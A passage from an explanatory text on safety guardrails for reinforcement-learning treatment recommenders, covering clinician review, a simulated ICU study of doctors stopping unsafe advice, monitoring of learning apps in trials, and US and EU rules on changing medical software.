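The better version also has drawbacks. A patient without a sensor could get a hard session by doing a finger-prick test, but every night would still count as unknown. If such patients made up more than 10% of a group, the app would withdraw hard sessions from everyone in it. The designers could place these patients in a separate group limited to walks, or lend them sensors. They should also count how many days each patient spends on the fallback, because a patient assigned rest for weeks loses the benefit of exercise without triggering a limit on harm. A clinician could contact anyone who spends three days in a row on the fallback.

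Neither version would detect a knee injury, because nobody listed injuries as a harm. The app also needs a simple way for patients to report problems its designers did not anticipate, and a person to read the reports.

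## Clinician review, monitoring and legal limits on change

A clinician who reads a recommendation before it reaches the patient can catch dangers that no rule covers. The protection this gives depends largely on what happens to the recommendation if the clinician does nothing.

### Three kinds of human control

In advisory use, the software shows a recommendation and the clinician decides separately what to do. With approval before action, the software prepares an order, such as a new insulin dose, which takes effect only if a clinician accepts it. Under autonomous action with override, the order takes effect unless someone stops it.

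If the clinician is away for an hour, the first two arrangements keep the patient on the existing treatment, which prevents a bad change but also delays a good one. An autonomous system keeps adjusting treatment, so the override protects the patient only if someone is watching. Some products have to run autonomously because nobody could approve every decision. For example, an insulin pump that adjusts its delivery every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day.

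Zhao points out that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore recommendations, so the patient receives a joint policy. If the software recommends action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, and a clinician who sees $a$ gives treatment $b$ with probability $h(b\mid s,a)$, the patient receives $b$ with probability

$$\pi_{\text{joint}}(b\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,h(b\mid s,a).$$

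Testing $\pi$ alone does not show that $\pi_{\text{joint}}$ meets a limit on harm, because clinicians may block bad recommendations or replace good ones. The software also has to record both $a$ and $b$. Suppose the exercise app suggests a hard session, a nurse changes it to a walk, and the patient has no low blood sugar. If the log held only the suggestion, the app would learn that the hard session was safe.

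### How doctors responded to unsafe advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, while a researcher played the nurse. The doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation and then chose again. The doctor also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The main result therefore concerns a machine that acts on its own unless a doctor stops it, although the software in the experiment only gave advice.

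The researchers invented all six recommendations. Four were safe, and two involved extreme over- or underdosing, such as sharply raising the vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Across 228 cases, the doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. According to the paper's abstract, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure also counts cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation. In about six of the 76 unsafe cases, the doctor did neither.

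Junior doctors asked for a second opinion much more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they stopped unsafe advice. Unsafe advice also prompted more requests for help, which rose from 40% of cases before the doctors saw any recommendation to 57% afterwards. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. As a result, two doctors, both junior, accepted a recommendation they had intended to stop.

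Eye-tracking worked for 19 of the doctors. They looked at the software's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not pay significantly more attention to its explanations. They also did not look back more at the patient, the monitor or the chart. Festor and colleagues therefore question whether explanations protect against unsafe advice.

A recommendation can still influence a doctor who stops it. The doctors changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. Festor and colleagues measured influence as the change in the doctor's dose divided by the gap between the first dose and the recommended one. A doctor who planned a vasopressor dose of 0.10, saw a recommendation of 0.50 and settled on 0.18 would score 0.2. This score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor might therefore refuse a dangerous dose and still move towards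 it, although the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for help.

### Can clinicians be the main guardrail?

The argument for relying on clinicians is that they have information the software lacks. A doctor may learn from the family, for example, that a patient would refuse further treatment. Clinicians can also respond to harms that nobody listed in advance, explain a decision to the patient, and be held accountable for it. The simulation gives this argument some support, since doctors stopped most of the dangerous recommendations without a rule specifying which to stop.

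One objection is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough scrutiny. The simulation was a mild test of this because a third of the recommendations were unsafe, so doctors were often reminded that the software could be wrong. The researchers had also told them that nobody had yet tested it prospectively. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were unsafe, a reviewer might go months without finding an error and stop looking carefully.

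Workload is also a problem. The researchers allowed about seven minutes per case and put no time pressure on the doctors. At that pace, a doctor with 12 patients and hourly recommendations would need 84 minutes every hour to review them. A doctor who already knew the patients would be faster, but even two minutes each would take 24 minutes of every hour. Clinicians already override many ordinary alerts, so more reviews could make each one less careful.

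Clinicians also stop safe recommendations. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors responded as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 8 of the unsafe recommendations and 287 of the safe ones. Stopping the safe ones would do no harm if the doctors' own choices were equally good, but it would remove much of the benefit of a recommender that chose better than they do.

To reduce clinicians' workload, the software could send them only recommendations that are hard to reverse, differ greatly from current treatment or rest on uncertain predictions. Clinicians would then rely on the software to flag doubtful cases correctly. A hospital could also record doctors' independent judgement by asking them to choose a dose before they see the recommendation. Doctors in the simulation did this, but still often changed their minds. For tools that junior doctors use, Festor and colleagues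 suggest guaranteed access to senior advice.

Combining clinician review with hard limits seems better than relying on either alone, but the 83% figure would no longer apply. The unsafe recommendations in the simulation were extreme doses, and a well-designed limit would have removed many of them before review. Doctors would then face subtler errors and would probably catch a smaller share of them. Hospitals should therefore measure how well clinicians detect the errors that get past the other guardrails, and should not count review as a hard limit.

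### Monitoring an algorithm that learns during a trial

When an app makes thousands of small decisions, staff can watch the system as a whole instead of approving each one. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) defines algorithm fidelity as the algorithm's responsibility to protect participants and keep the data scientifically useful. Its example is the toothbrushing app Oralytics, which saved each state, action and reward, the probability of each action, the raw sensor data behind the reward, the random seeds, and every change to the code. With these records, researchers can reconstruct why a participant received a prompt on a given day and can evaluate other policies offline.

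The researchers sort faults by urgency. Red faults harm the participant's experience or the usefulness of the data, for example by sending far too many prompts, and need immediate attention. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, but a fallback keeps the app running while engineers fix them. Green faults need only a written record, so that researchers can account for them in the analysis.

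*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes what went wrong in Oralytics and in the cannabis app MiWaves.

| App | Fault | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The algorithm crashed on two occasions | Phones used their saved schedules, and engineers restarted the algorithm |
| Oralytics | The algorithm lost contact with its database three times | Affected participants got schedules with a 50% chance of each prompt |
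| Oralytics | Another program did not wait for all the schedules | Some participants received blank schedules until the next business day |
| Oralytics | App-use data were missing or unreadable for two participants | The algorithm stored the affected data but did not learn from them |
| MiWaves | Staff removed fraudulent participants, but nothing informed the algorithm | Some participants received decisions meant for others, for up to a day |
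| MiWaves | The computer ran short of memory twice | The algorithm and its database crashed, and the team added memory and an alert |
| MiWaves | A participant changed time zone and missed a check-in | The algorithm left the empty records out of its learning |

Most of these faults arose in the connections between programs rather than in what the algorithm had learned, so testing the learning method in simulation would not have revealed them. Automatic checks also missed some problems. Staff discovered the blank schedules because the dashboard showed prompts for only a few participants.

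The MiWaves team classed the mix-up between participants as yellow, which is reasonable when the worst result is an unsuitable message. The same fault would be far more serious in a product such as an insulin recommender, where giving one patient another's dose could kill. The fallback, a harmless 50% chance of a prompt, would also have to change, because giving insulin at random would be unsafe. Trella and colleagues note that when an action can have side effects, as with a drug, the trial should restrict the available actions according to the participant's state.

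Their framework sets out which faults need urgent repair but gives no rule for pausing a trial. Designers need to decide separately when to pause learning, recommendations and the trial. In the exercise app, if data were unreadable, the app could freeze the policy at its last good version. A mix-up between patients should immediately stop all personalised suggestions and switch everyone to rest. If low-sugar events exceeded the limit, the app should withdraw hard sessions while an independent safety board decided whether the trial could continue. Monitoring for software faults would not detect an excess of low-sugar events. Zhao also recommends monitoring patient outcomes, subgroups and clinicians' overrides, with review or a return to an earlier version if they change materially.

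The engineers who repair the software should not be free to change its safety limits. In Oralytics, staff checked prompt counts every day and contacted the engineers if a count crossed a preset threshold. For research covered by US federal rules, an ethics board must approve changes to the study before they take effect, except when researchers need to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants. Similarly, a sensible rule for the exercise app would let researchers lower the limit on low-sugar events at once if patients were in danger, but require the board's approval to raise it. Researchers should also record the date of each change, because changing a limit after the results come in can make a harmful policy appear to pass.

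### What US regulators require

A medical device that learns after approval is no longer the version the FDA assessed. To address this, the agency lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time.

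Predetermined change control plans are optional and can cover changes that software makes automatically, which the National Law Review describes as continuous learning. The manufacturer should set guardrails on the range of automatic updates and state how often it expects them, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a law firm's summary of the previous version of the guidance.

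In an example from FDA's slides on that version, a manufacturer may make its imaging software faster at finding possible cancers, as long as accuracy does not fall below a level fixed in advance. That minimum works like a guardrail metric. Changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the manufacturer must consider their combined effect. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

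For the exercise app, a plan might allow monthly retraining if the new policy passes a test for low-blood-sugar events. It could not allow the app to start recommending insulin doses if the FDA had authorised the app only to suggest exercise. Such plans are still an awkward fit for reinforcement learning, because the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, while a learning recommender may arrive at a policy that nobody described in advance. The manufacturer would probably have to specify a range of permitted policies and a test that each one must pass before use.

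Some software avoids these rules because the law does not count it as a device. Congress created an exemption for certain decision-support software in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. The FDA's current interpretation dates from 29 January 2026 and appears in full in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, including continuous glucose readings.
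- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The exercise app would fail because it analyses continuous glucose readings and advises patients directly. A sepsis recommender that gives a single dose would probably fail the third condition. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, but doctors disagree about the best doses for sepsis. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will decide that only one option is appropriate, and that the FDA removed most of its earlier language on time-critical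 decisions. But urgency can still matter, since the FDA continues to treat software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours as a device.

The fourth condition assumes that a professional who can examine the reasons for a recommendation will not rely on it too much. The intensive care simulation gives some reason to doubt this, because doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was dangerous than when it was safe.

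The FDA has a separate policy for low-risk products that promote general wellness. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm's bulletin on the January 2026 revisions, advises companies to validate what these products tell users and to avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. An app that encourages healthy adults to walk could fall under this policy, and the FDA might not review its guardrails. An app that decides when people on insulin can exercise safely would be much harder to describe as a wellness product.

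### What European law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software with a medical purpose but not apps intended only for lifestyle or wellbeing. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government to check devices. The requirements are strictest where a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and any remaining risk must be acceptable weighed against the benefit to patients. A guardrail that prevented a few injuries by withholding a very effective treatment could therefore fail this standard.

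The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes medical software that needs a notified body's assessment. These systems must keep logs automatically. Their design must let the people overseeing them disregard or reverse their output and stop them safely, and must help those people stay aware of automation bias.

Developers of systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort the data those systems later learn from. For example, if the exercise app stopped suggesting hard sessions to older patients after a few early lows, it would collect no evidence that most of them could exercise safely. Keeping random variation in the prompts, as Oralytics did, is one way to prevent this where the extra risk is acceptable.

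A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment under the AI Act. Changes that a system makes through learning do not count as substantial if the developer set them out in advance and the first assessment covered them. This resembles the FDA's change control plans. But the exemption applies only under the AI Act, and the EU's medical device rules separately require a notified body to approve certain changes that could affect safety or performance.

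The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2027. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Medical devices are already subject to the Medical Device Regulation.

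### Who decides how much harm is acceptable?

None of these rules sets a limit on how many episodes of low blood sugar an exercise app may cause. The developer usually proposes one, with supporting evidence, and an outside body may have the power to reject it.

| Setting | Who proposes the limit | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | Researchers | An ethics board |
| Device under FDA review | Manufacturer | FDA |
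| EU device that needs independent assessment | Manufacturer | A notified body |
| US wellness app or exempt decision support | Developer | No device regulator before release |

Patients have no guaranteed vote in any of these settings. They can refuse to join a trial or use a product, but refusing doesn't let them choose a different balance of benefit and harm. The AI Act's preamble says that developers should involve outside stakeholders in choosing safety measures when relevant, which lets developers decide when it is relevant. Patients may also have little influence on the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA issued its January guidance on decision support and wellness products without first seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The agency does accept comments on its guidance after issuing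 it.

Developers often turn to clinical experts instead. Intensive care specialists defined the safety rules for the AI Clinician, according to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*. Specialists are well placed to judge which doses are dangerous, but they have no special authority on how much exercise or glucose control is worth giving up to avoid one frightening night.

Developers could give patients a say without letting each person remove essential protections. A panel that includes people on insulin could choose the exercise app's overall limit before anyone sees the trial results, using estimates of how much activity and how many low-blood-sugar events to expect at each possible limit. Individual patients could then set stricter limits, such as no hard sessions in the evening. A patient who wanted to accept more risk would need a clinician's agreement, and neither could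 exceed the outer limit that the regulator had reviewed.
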